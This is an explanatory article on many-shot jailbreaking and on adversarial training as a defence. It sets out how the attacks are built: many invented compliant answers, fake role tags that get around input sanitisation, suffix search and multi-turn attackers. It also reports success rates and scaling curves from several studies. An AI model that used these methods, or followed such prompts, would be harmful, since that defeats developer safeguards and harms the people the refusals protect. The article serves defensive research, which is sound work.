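# Training language models on many-shot jailbreak examples as a defence

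## What are many-shot jailbreaks and adversarial training?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it not to do. A many-shot jailbreak places many invented examples of an assistant misbehaving before the attacker's real request, so that the model copies them. The attacker needs no secret phrase or access to the model's inner workings, but the model must be able to read a long prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) named the attack and measured how its effectiveness grows with the prompt's length. One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds such prompts to the model's training data and pairs each with the safe answer the model should have given.

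### Roles, refusals and learning from a prompt

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it receives a whole conversation as a single stream of tokens. Role tags mark where the user's message stops and the model's reply begins. The software around the model adds them using a fixed layout, called the chat template, which wraps every message in special markers and labels it with a role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists three traditional roles: system (the developer's standing instructions), user and assistant. Many systems add another role for the output of tools such as web search.

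Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the tags in modern templates are special tokens that cannot occur inside a message. If a user types out the characters of a tag, the software turns them into ordinary text. A model could therefore always establish who wrote what by looking back to the last genuine tag, but in practice models also go by the style of a passage and by anything that resembles a tag. When Edelman and colleagues planted fake user messages in the output of tools, all but one of the models in their simple test carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time, and the exception did so 72.5% of the time. This attack differs from many-shot jailbreaking, but the same weakness matters there because a many-shot jailbreak can present a made-up conversation inside a single user message.

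A model learns what each role means from its training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which text in the system role is authoritative and text in the user role may contain anything, including typing errors, rudeness and harmful requests. Text in the assistant role usually shows the model following instructions within its limits. Transcripts in which the assistant answers one forbidden question after another are presumably rare in the training data.

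Models learn to refuse in the same stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts together with the answers they want and adjust its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, until those answers become more likely. Some of the prompts are harmful, and the answers paired with them are refusals. Few of these pairs are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs, and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

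A model that refuses a harmful question asked alone may still answer it in a different setting. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count refusal training among Google DeepMind's safeguards against misuse, but add that this training must also make the model resistant to jailbreaks. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models and warn against treating any of them as a reliable defence.

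In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists English words, each followed by its French translation, the model will translate the next English word without being told to. Users rely on this ability for summaries, arithmetic and many tasks that no developer foresaw. But it also works on patterns that the developer doesn't want the model to continue.

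### The structure of the attack

Suppose that a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a novel. An attacker writes a question about how some novel ends and, directly below it, an invented reply in which an assistant tells all. Then comes a second novel with a second obliging reply, and so on for a couple of hundred novels. At the very end the attacker asks about the one book whose ending they actually want. None of the earlier exchanges took place. Each invented question-and-answer pair is a shot, and the prompt as a whole has the form

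q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*

where n is the number of shots and q* is the real request. It is now the model's turn to write, and everything before that point suggests that the next thing in the sequence is an answer.

Real attacks use harmful requests in place of the novels. Anil and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, to generate hundreds of questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue, added the target question and sent everything as a single query. This required access through a programming interface, since the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude did not let users insert an invented history. The attack still works after some changes of wording and topic.

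Shorter versions of the attack came first. Wei and colleagues showed that ten such pairs could raise the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer) from 1% to 87% on Vicuna, an open model, according to *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026). Longer versions became possible as context windows grew. At the start of 2023, a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, held about 4,000 tokens, or one long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million or more, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research. Standard safety training was coping with the short attacks by then, but the long ones were new.

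### What the attack did to the models of 2023

The main target was Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model of 2023. In the summary that Anil and colleagues give, the attack did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. The detailed figures are less tidy. For requests that break the usage policies of AI companies, harmful answers became more common as follows:

| Shots | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
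|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Claude 2.0, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples, classified answers as harmful or not. Its classifications matched human labels about 98% of the time.

The number of shots needed to jailbreak a model depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. At 205 shots, many requests still failed, although success rates were rising and showed no sign of a plateau in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Far fewer shots were needed to make Claude 2.0 insult its user. When the assistant in the invented dialogues answered harmless questions with insults, Claude 2.0 did the same more than half the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256.

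The same caution applies to the comparison between models. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, Mistral 7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, and found that around 128 shots were enough to make all of them adopt the harmful behaviour. But they used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, and a one-word answer is much easier to extract than a page of forbidden instructions.

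All five models date from 2023, and developers have since made their products harder to jailbreak. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* reports that prompts with harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form never jailbroke GPT-5.4 in its tests, although those prompts contained only a few examples.

### Measuring the attack

A success rate doesn't show how close a failed attack came to working. An attack that fails every time at both 4 and 8 shots scores zero at both, even if the model was closer to complying at 8. Researchers therefore also measure the probability that the model assigns to a given harmful answer, whether or not it would produce that answer. They report this as a negative log-likelihood (NLL), the logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed. An answer with a probability of one half has an NLL of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has an NLL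 of about 4.6, so a lower NLL for a harmful answer means a stronger attack. An answer's NLL is the sum of the values for its tokens, so a long answer can have an NLL in the hundreds.

In the notation above, the quantity is the average of

−log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)

over many target questions and many selections of shots, where a* is a harmful answer to q*. It is a proxy, as Ackerman and Panickssery say. It tracks one particular bad answer, and a model might refuse, or might give a different bad answer.

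When Anil and colleagues plotted NLL against the number of shots, the points followed a power law:

NLL(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

C is the intercept, which sets where the curve starts. At one shot the formula gives C + K, so a large C means the model is very unlikely to give the harmful answer after a single example. The exponent, α, sets how fast additional examples take effect. Each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), and if α were zero, adding examples would have no effect. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows without limit. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, and α is the steepness of its descent, which is why some papers call the exponent the slope.

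The effect of a defence depends on which of the three parameters it changes. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that C is 400, α is 0.1, K is zero, and the attack succeeds once the NLL falls to 200. The attacker then needs 1,024 shots. Raising C by a fifth, to 480, increases this to about 6,300, which is inconvenient for the attacker but still fits into a large enough context window. Halving α instead, with C still at 400, increases it to more than a million. If K were above 200, no number of shots would be enough.

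Ackerman and Panickssery found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Anil and colleagues found similar curves for harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, where more examples made the correct answer more probable. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have higher exponents, meaning they learned faster from the prompt and the attack needed fewer shots.

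If the attack is ordinary in-context learning applied to bad examples, a defence that weakens it may also weaken an ability that users want. The evidence for a common mechanism is suggestive, since two processes can follow the same curve for different reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, go further and treat the shots as a kind of temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. In two open models, they found that as the number of shots rose from 1 to 16, the internal representation of a fixed harmful question moved from the region where harmful requests normally lie into the region of harmless ones. Their mathematical argument that the shots are equivalent to fine-tuning is an approximation that assumes small, smooth changes.

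### Adversarial training

Adversarial training came to language models from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier choose the wrong label by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by training the classifier on the altered pictures with their correct labels. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) and Madry and colleagues (2018), and describes it as two nested steps. The inner step searches for the change to the input that does the most damage to the current model. The outer step adjusts the model's weights to reduce that damage, and the search then starts again on the adjusted model. For chat models, the aim shifts somewhat, from keeping the label the same after an alteration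 to avoiding harmful output whatever the prompt.

Strictly speaking, training is adversarial only if it includes the inner search. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for training on a fixed collection of attacks assembled beforehand. Ackerman and Panickssery, for example, use the term adversarial fine-tuning for their work on many-shot jailbreaks, although they built their examples in advance. A fixed collection is simpler to handle, but the model changes during training and the attacks do not, so by the end they may target weaknesses the model no longer has and miss the ones that remain. Regenerating the attacks during training keeps them aimed at the model's current weaknesses, but it requires running the search repeatedly.

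A similar choice arises when researchers test a defence. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested their defended models against a fixed pool of jailbreaks and against an adaptive attacker, a second language model. They trained a new attacker against each defended model, but used its attacks only for testing. During training, they kept the jailbreak prompts the same and regenerated the defended model's own responses.

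Researchers disagree about whether this training stops many-shot jailbreaks. Developers train on prompts of limited length and attackers can write longer ones, so the training might protect a model at every length or might only raise the number of shots an attacker needs. Anil and colleagues concluded that it raised the number; Ackerman and Panickssery found that it could also reduce how much each added shot helps the attacker. Attackers can also switch to another style of jailbreak, and *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that adversarial training in general may not carry robustness over from one kind of attack to another. The same request can also be written in another tense, language or format, and it is far from obvious that a training set of practical size could cover enough of these variations.

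## How are many-shot attacks turned into training examples?

To turn a many-shot jailbreak into a supervised fine-tuning example, the developer keeps the attack and ends it with a safe answer instead of the harmful one the attacker wanted. The developer must also choose the number of shots, the role tags and the harmless material to include with the attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery describe a full procedure, which they applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

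### Building an attack with a safe ending

Training examples are built from a list of questions, each paired with an answer in which an assistant misbehaves. Ackerman and Panickssery used two such lists. In one, the assistant answers harmful questions, and in the other, built from the data of Anil and colleagues, it insults the user. Both lists also include a proper answer to every question, which is a refusal if the question is harmful and a polite reply otherwise.

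To build an attack with n shots, the researchers randomly drew one question as the target and n other question-answer pairs as the context. They put the n pairs, with their bad answers unchanged, before the target question and replaced the target's bad answer with the proper one. They did this for 24 different targets at each length. The insult attacks ranged from 8 to 65 shots and the harmful-question attacks from 8 to 49, the most that would reliably fit into their 8,192-token context window. In every example, the assistant therefore misbehaves many times in a row and then behaves properly in the final answer, which is the part the model has to write.

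Half of the attacks used genuine role tags. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer can insert these tags, so the model receives the invented exchanges in the same format as a real conversation history. A company that hosts a model can prevent this by removing genuine role tags from user messages, which is called input sanitisation. The attacker then has to invent substitutes, such as "Assistant" in brackets, and put the whole fake conversation inside one user message.

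The other half of the training attacks imitated this situation. For each prompt, Ackerman and Panickssery picked invented tags at random from a set of plausible ones. The tags stayed the same from shot to shot in some examples and varied in others. This variety makes it harder for the model to rely on memorising a few suspicious tags. They believe these examples were essential, because without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

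### Which tokens the model learns from

During fine-tuning, the model reads the whole example and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The training software turns these probabilities into a loss, a number that is high when the model found the text improbable, and then adjusts the weights to lower it. The developer can choose which tokens count:

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

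Here θ stands for the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise. Setting mₜ to 0 for some tokens is called loss masking. In the attack examples, only the tokens of the final, safe answer count.

Take the model from the previous section that must never give away the ending of a novel. A training example with three shots and invented tags would look like this:

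| Part of the example | Placeholder content | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine tag | Start of the user's message | No |
| Shot 1 | Question about novel A, then its ending | No |
| Shot 2 | Question about novel B, then its ending | No |
| Shot 3 | Question about novel C, then its ending | No |
| Real request | Question about novel D | No |
| Genuine tag | Start of the assistant's message | No |
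| Final answer | "I can't reveal how D ends, but I can describe its themes." | Yes |

If the loss also covered the first three answers, the training would teach the model to give endings away. This mistake is easy to make when an attack uses genuine tags, because the loss in an ordinary conversation covers everything the assistant wrote, and the invented answers carry the assistant's tag too. The software therefore has to compute the loss on only the last message of an attack.

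The masked text still affects what the model learns, because the probability of the final answer depends on everything before it. Training therefore changes how the model responds to the shots without training it to write them. But only a small share of the text counts towards the loss. If 49 shots and a target fill about 8,000 tokens, each pair takes up roughly 160, so a short refusal makes up 1% of the example or less.

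Ackerman and Panickssery also tried counting some of the invented answers in training, reasoning that this would force the model to distinguish more sharply between a fake assistant and the real one. This was very effective at weakening the influence of additional shots, and the model's answers looked fine. They still abandoned the method as too dangerous, because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour along with the distinction.

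In another variant, the researchers added one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal representation of user text and another to that of assistant text while fine-tuning on the attacks, so that the model would not have to rely on tags to tell the two apart. They tried several ways of choosing the patterns, including learning them during training, but none reliably beat plain fine-tuning.

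### The harmless part of the mix

A model trained only on attacks could lower its loss by learning a cruder rule than the intended one, such as refusing every long prompt or ignoring examples altogether. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore mixed two kinds of harmless material into the training data.

The first consists of ordinary conversations on science and everyday topics, from two public datasets. The conversations varied in length from 1 to 40, with 12 at each length where they fitted into the context window, and the loss included all of the assistant's messages. These examples train the model to keep answering normally after a long history, which is usually innocent.

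The training data also included a small number of in-context learning tasks, in which the model has to continue a sequence of numbers. A program generated the tasks, and all the worked examples were in one user message, as in an attack with invented tags. Only the last answer counted, and the model could get it right only by working out the pattern from the examples. Because these prompts have much the same layout as the attacks, the model can't use the layout alone to decide whether to follow the examples. It should follow them when they show a number pattern and ignore them when they show an assistant misbehaving.

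The full training set had about 4,000 examples. In pilot runs, the loss on examples held back from training stopped improving at around this size. If the attacks covered every whole number of shots in the two ranges, they made up 2,400 of the examples, or about 60%. Training ran for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and it could change all of the model's layers. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. This low value suits a method meant to add to a model's existing safety training without changing the rest of its behaviour.

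### Supervised and reinforcement learning at Anthropic

Anil and colleagues had earlier tried two kinds of training on models from the Claude family. Their supervised version used much shorter attacks, with 1 to 10 shots, and they tested the result on prompts with up to 30. They also varied the examples more systematically. The questions in the shots, the answers in the shots and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which makes eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless, so it broke the pattern in the four combinations where the answers in the shots were harmful and continued it in the rest. They wanted the model to answer safely whatever came before the question, without losing its ability to work with long prompts.

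The question-answer pairs with harmless answers, whether the question was harmful or harmless, came from datasets Anthropic used to train models of human preferences. Anil and colleagues got the harmful answers by prompting a helpful-only model, the kind they also used to write attacks.

They tracked the effect over as much as 1.07 billion tokens of training. Ackerman and Panickssery used 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each, for a total of no more than about 33 million. The two teams disagree about whether such training reduces the exponent. The amount of training is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the team with the more pessimistic result used far more text. The length of the attacks, the invented tags and the choice of model are more plausible explanations.

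Reinforcement learning doesn't require a prepared answer to each attack. Anil and colleagues started from a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. They replaced the prompts normally used to teach harmlessness at this stage with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. A preference model, which rates answers by how much people would favour them, scored the responses and gave harmful ones a low score. In some runs, the attacks made up as much as half of all prompts, with no qualitative difference in the result.

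The advantage of this method over copying prepared refusals is that it corrects the harmful answers the model actually produces and lets the model settle on a refusal in its own words. Its weakness is that the penalty has an effect only if the attack works at least some of the time, so the model learns little about resisting from prompts it already resists. The answers are new at every step, but the attacks aren't adapted to the model as it changes. Neither of Anthropic's methods was adversarial training in the strict sense, and both left the exponent largely unchanged.

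### Searching for the attack during training

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, did include the search. The attack they trained against is the adversarial suffix, a string of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes the model comply when it follows a harmful request. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer y_harm, the attacker looks for the suffix s of a given length that minimises

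−log p_θ(y_harm | x + s)

where x + s is the request with the suffix attached. This is the same NLL that measures the strength of a many-shot attack, except that here the attacker lowers it by choosing tokens and not by adding shots.

There are too many possible suffixes to try them all, because each position can hold any of the tens of thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary. The usual method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with an arbitrary suffix and uses the model's gradients (which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output) to shortlist promising replacement tokens. It tests a batch of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats. When Anil and colleagues used this method to see whether suffixes would strengthen many-shot prompts, they ran 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 trials in total.

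Once the search has produced a suffix, the training step teaches the model to give a safe answer, y_safe, in spite of it. The safety loss is the average, over a set of harmful requests, of

L_safe(θ) = −log p_θ(y_safe | x + s)

A second term, the utility loss, is the average over ordinary instructions u and their normal answers y:

L_util(θ) = −log p_θ(y | u)

The full objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

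α L_safe(θ) + (1 − α) L_util(θ)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, only safety counts, and a model that refused everything could do very well. If α is 0, the model trains on ordinary instructions and learns nothing from the attacks. The suffix s in the safety loss depends on θ, because the search runs against the model as it stands at that point in training.

Fu and colleagues applied this to five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They took the harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing jailbreaks, and the ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To save computation, they left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones in the layers that decide which earlier tokens the model attends to. Each run used a fixed suffix length of between 5 and 50 tokens.

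The search takes up much of the computing time, and researchers have looked for ways to shorten it. According to Fu and colleagues, HarmBench saved partly optimised suffixes and resumed from them instead of starting from scratch each time. Other researchers search over the lists of numbers that the model converts its tokens into. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient directly, but the result may not match any text that an attacker could type.

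Ackerman and Panickssery's recipe fits the same formula, except that the prompt does not depend on θ. A many-shot prompt replaces the suffix, and the share of harmless examples serves as α.

### Attackers that hold a conversation

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker leads the model towards a harmful answer over several messages. As in a many-shot jailbreak, the earlier exchanges make the model more likely to comply with the last request. But here the model writes the replies itself, so the attacker has to react to them and can't prepare the whole prompt in advance.

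Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained one language model to conduct such conversations and another to resist them. To make the attacker, they prepared 400 sample attacks and fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on the 100 that were least alike. The samples include requests for the opposite of the attack's real goal, requests split into innocuous parts, and role play. Before each message, the attacker writes out its reasoning about the state of the conversation.

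Guo and colleagues then trained the two models over three rounds. In each round, they drew 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts and generated conversations of up to five turns between the models. They then went back to points within these conversations, sampled alternative replies and continued each version to its end. They rewarded the defender for conversations that ended harmlessly and helpfully, and the attacker for drawing out unsafe replies and for varying its approach. They then updated both models and used the new versions in the next round. In the first round, the defender often produced no safe replies, so they had its harmful replies rewritten using a safety prompt.

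They scored the end of the conversation because an early reply can look innocent and still prepare the ground for a harmful one. Suppose that r and r′ are two possible replies at the same point, and that the conversations they lead to earn the defender rewards R and R′. The training minimises

( (1/η) [ log (π_new(r) / π_old(r)) − log (π_new(r′) / π_old(r′)) ] − (R − R′) )²

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the defender gives to a reply before and after the update. The expression is zero when the update has shifted the balance between the two replies, on a logarithmic scale, by η times the difference in reward. A reply that leads to a much better ending thus becomes much more likely relative to its alternative, and two replies with equally good endings keep their relative odds. The constant η controls how far the model moves in one round.

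*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) searches for attack conversations using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from board-game programs. The attacker can bring in related background, break the request into parts, or ask from a respectable point of view, such as that of a safety inspector. The search tries many sequences of these moves and returns more often to openings that have led to success. For each turn, it records the number of visits and successes.

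These records also determine the training data. Yan and colleagues used the conversations that ended in a harmful answer, and also earlier turns from which the share of successful attacks exceeded a threshold, even if the model's reply at that turn was harmless. The model rewrote each of its replies to be safer, and training then raised the probability of the rewritten version relative to the original. Training therefore uses the harmful answer directly, whereas the objective of Fu and colleagues uses it only in the search.

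The search in *MUSE* responds to a particular model, but Yan and colleagues ran only one round of search and training. They searched against Llama-3-8B, then trained it and two other models on the resulting conversations. They name repeated rounds as a possible improvement. Both methods also seem to help against many-shot jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues found that each cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by more than half.

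### What a fixed dataset lacks

A fixed dataset becomes outdated as the model trains, and its attacks also vary in strength. When the shots are chosen at random, some prompts will fail against the model even before training, and the model learns less from those than from the successful attacks that a search concentrates on.

Guo and colleagues' results give some support to repeating the search. Their attacker succeeded against the original Zephyr model 67% of the time after one round and 74.5% after three, so the later rounds did produce stronger attacks. The final attacker succeeded 42.5% of the time against a defender trained for one round and 23.5% against one trained for three. But each round also gave the defender more training data, so these figures don't show how much of its improvement came from the new attacks and how much from the additional data.

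A loop can also only produce attacks that its search can find. A search over suffixes will never produce a many-shot prompt, and Guo and colleagues concede that their attacker is limited by the coverage and quality of the handwritten templates it started from.

For the basic many-shot jailbreak, the lack of a search probably matters less than for suffixes. A random string of tokens rarely works as an attack, but a random selection of harmful question-and-answer pairs does if there are enough of them. Anil and colleagues built their attacks from shuffled pairs, so a training set built the same way is a fair match for them. It is a poorer match for attacks found by testing many selections, orders and tags and keeping whichever most lowers the NLL of a harmful answer.

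To prepare a model for that attacker, a developer would have to run the same search during training and repeat it as the model changed. This would take a lot of compute, because each trial could require the model to process thousands of tokens, compared with a short request plus a few dozen tokens in the suffix search.

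## Does training on many-shot attacks stop them or only delay them?

Anil and colleagues concluded that training on many-shot attacks only delays them, since an attacker can still succeed by using more shots. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a different model on longer attacks and found that additional shots lost most or all of their effect. The two teams disagree about the exponent of the curve, which can be measured, but neither tested its trained models on more than 48 shots.

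### A higher intercept and the same exponent

Anil and colleagues began with ordinary safety training, which contained no many-shot attacks. They tested the model with attacks of increasing length at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, harmful answers to prompts with few or no shots became less probable, so the intercept rose. The exponent did not fall, and they concluded that more training of this kind would not protect a model against attacks of every length.

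Supervised fine-tuning on the attacks themselves, with 1 to 10 shots each, gave the same result. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a question with no shots before it. But in tests with up to 30 shots, the probability of a harmful answer still rose with the number of shots about as steeply as before. This was true whether the questions in the shots were harmful or harmless, as long as the invented answers were harmful. The floor, K, didn't change significantly either, though raising it was another way the training could have worked.

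The curve flattened only when the shots showed an assistant behaving properly. Extra examples of this kind eventually stopped making a proper answer more probable, because training had already made such answers likely. Extra harmful examples continued to make a harmful answer more probable.

Reinforcement learning on the attacks also raised the intercept without changing the exponent. But prepared harmless answers became less probable too. Anil and colleagues suspect that the model's own answers had moved away from the wording of the prepared ones. This drift could also account for part of the higher intercept, since a model can assign a low probability to a particular harmful text just because it no longer writes in that style. They also tested whether training had changed how evenly the model spreads its probability over the available tokens. Adjusting this spread directly, through a setting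 called temperature, moved the intercept much less than training had.

### What a higher intercept is worth

If K is zero and an attack succeeds once the NLL falls to a threshold T, the number of shots it needs is

n = (C / T)^(1/α)

The table applies this to invented numbers, with T set to 1. The last column assumes 160 tokens per shot, roughly the length of Ackerman and Panickssery's harmful-question shots.

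| | C | α | Shots needed | Length of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 10,000 tokens |
| Intercept doubled | 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 41,000 tokens |
| Exponent halved | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 655,000 tokens |
| Exponent reduced to zero | 8 | 0 | No number is enough | – |

Doubling the intercept multiplies the number of shots the attack needs by 2^(1/α), which is four here. Halving the exponent squares the number. Even then the attack would fit into a context window of a million tokens, so a smaller exponent also only delays the attack, though by much more. Only an exponent of zero, or a K above the threshold, stops the attack at every length.

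A delay can be enough for a model with a short context window. Anil and colleagues accept this, but note that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the many-shot prompt with another jailbreak. In one experiment, every shot and the final question included an added line in which the assistant cheerfully agrees to help, and harmful answers became more frequent at every length they tested. In the invented example, a second jailbreak that brought C back from 16 to 8 would cut the attack from 256 shots to 64. Raising the intercept also helps less when a model learns quickly from its prompt. If α were 1, doubling C would only double the number of shots needed.

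Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe the same problem with a different formula. They treat the model as if it were weighing evidence about what kind of text it is reading. It starts with a prior, an initial degree of belief in each possibility, and every shot shifts that belief. With two possibilities, an assistant that misbehaves and one that doesn't, their formula implies that after n shots

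odds of misbehaviour = (ρ_bad / ρ_good) × (P_bad / P_good)^(kn)

where ρ_bad and ρ_good are the priors, P_bad and P_good are the probabilities that each kind of assistant would give answers like those in the shots, and k is the rate at which the model learns from an example. Suppose that each shot doubles the odds. If safety training makes the initial odds a thousand times smaller, the attacker can make up the difference with about ten more shots. The attack slows down only if training also changes P or k.

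Arora and colleagues used this formula to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction and safety training. Their attacks used harmful questions from HarmBench and three sets of questions about undesirable personality traits. The trained version had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough shots the formula's probability for the harmful pattern still came close to 1. This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found for ordinary safety training on a model from another company. But the result depends on the formula, and across seven models, most differences in fit between it and three alternatives, including the power law, were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models reason as the formula describes.

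### Nearly flat curves on Llama 3.1

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with the later version of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested it on four sets of attacks. Two sets, one of harmful questions and one of insults, used unseen examples from the collections behind the training data. The other two used harmful questions from elsewhere. For each of 100 target questions, they lengthened the prompt from 0 to 48 shots by adding two at a time to those already there, so any change in the NLL came from the added shots and not from a new selection.

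Before training, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers fell steadily as the prompts got longer. After training, it fell much more slowly, and in several cases it did not fall at all.

The model also wrote its own answers to the longest attacks, which had 48 shots in three collections and 28 in the third set of harmful questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. Where the judges differed, the table gives both figures. The columns for invented tags cover attacks that had to get around input sanitisation.

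| Attack | Genuine tags, before training | Genuine tags, after training | Invented tags, before training | Invented tags, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | 54–56% | 98% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 78–79% | 96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% | 27–46% | 98–99% |

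With no shots in the prompt, the model answered appropriately at least 92% of the time both before and after training, and the differences were not significant. It had little room to refuse questions without shots more often, so the training worked mainly by making it resist the shots. In three of the four collections, the trained model did about as well against the longest attack as it did with no attack. In the other, the third source of harmful questions, its rate of appropriate answers fell from 99–100% with no attack to 96% against the longest attack.

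These percentages come from 100 answers per condition, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so it answered each prompt only once. A real attacker can try again with other shots or with random sampling. A 2% failure rate is low for a single attempt, but an attacker who can make hundreds may need only one to succeed.

### How far the flat curves extend

On the first set of harmful questions, the trained model's NLL still fell slightly as shots were added, so Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many shots it would take for the model to start giving harmful answers. Before training, the model had answered appropriately about 94% of the time after 4 shots with genuine tags, and almost always after 48 shots with invented ones. They compared the NLL in these two conditions and estimated that failures start at about 1.0. This must be an average per token, because a total of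 1.0 would mean that the model reproduced an entire prepared answer word for word more than a third of the time. They then extended the trained model's curve to an NLL of 1.0, which it reached at about 256 shots.

On this set, their estimate also describes a delay. The estimate is rough because it takes the failure point from the untrained model and extends the curve to more than five times the longest attack they tested. It is also very sensitive to the exponent when the curve is nearly flat. With the same intercept, halving the exponent would move the failure point from 256 shots to 256², or about 65,000.

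Predictions also depend on which formula is fitted to the curve. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted several formulas to the first 5% of the points on each learning curve and used them to predict the rest. The average relative error was 0.049 for their own formula and 0.062 for the power law. A variant of the power law with an extra parameter fitted the complete curves about as well as the others, but its prediction error was 0.114. A good fit up to 48 shots is therefore weak evidence about what happens at 256.

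The estimate also matters more than Ackerman and Panickssery suggest. They put the 256-shot attack at about 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token context window they give for the model. But Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) gives the 8B model's window as 128,000 tokens. The lower figure matches the previous generation, since Meta's developer page *Artificial Intelligence* describes an increase from 8,000 to 128,000. The attack that might defeat the trained model would therefore take up only a quarter of its window. At 160 tokens per shot, an attacker could fit in about 800 shots. The tests covered roughly the first sixteenth of the available length.

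Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might steepen in longer attacks. They doubt it, because Anil and colleagues saw no such change on larger models with hundreds of shots. But those models had not been trained on attacks of 8 to 49 shots. A model trained to resist attacks in that range could well behave differently on longer ones, and results from models without that training can't rule this out. If the curve does steepen, Ackerman and Panickssery suggest training on longer attacks. This would extend the protected range, but it would still be unclear what happens beyond it.

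### Removing the genuine tags

Input sanitisation changes the attack instead of the model. Sanitisation alone brought the untrained Llama model to 99% or 100% appropriate answers on all three sets of harmful questions, and training produced no visible further improvement. Sanitisation worked less well on the insults, where the untrained model still gave inappropriate answers to more than half of the sanitised attacks. The difference between the two defences is clearer in the NLL measurements than in the percentages. Sanitisation flattened the untrained model's curve, training usually flattened it more, and the combination flattened and raised it.

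Anil and colleagues had found sanitisation much less useful. To test what happens when an attacker can't use the ordinary layout, they swapped the user and assistant tags, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult attacks, these changes moved the intercept but had little effect on the exponent. If anything, they made the attacks stronger, perhaps because the model had seen no such layouts in its safety training.

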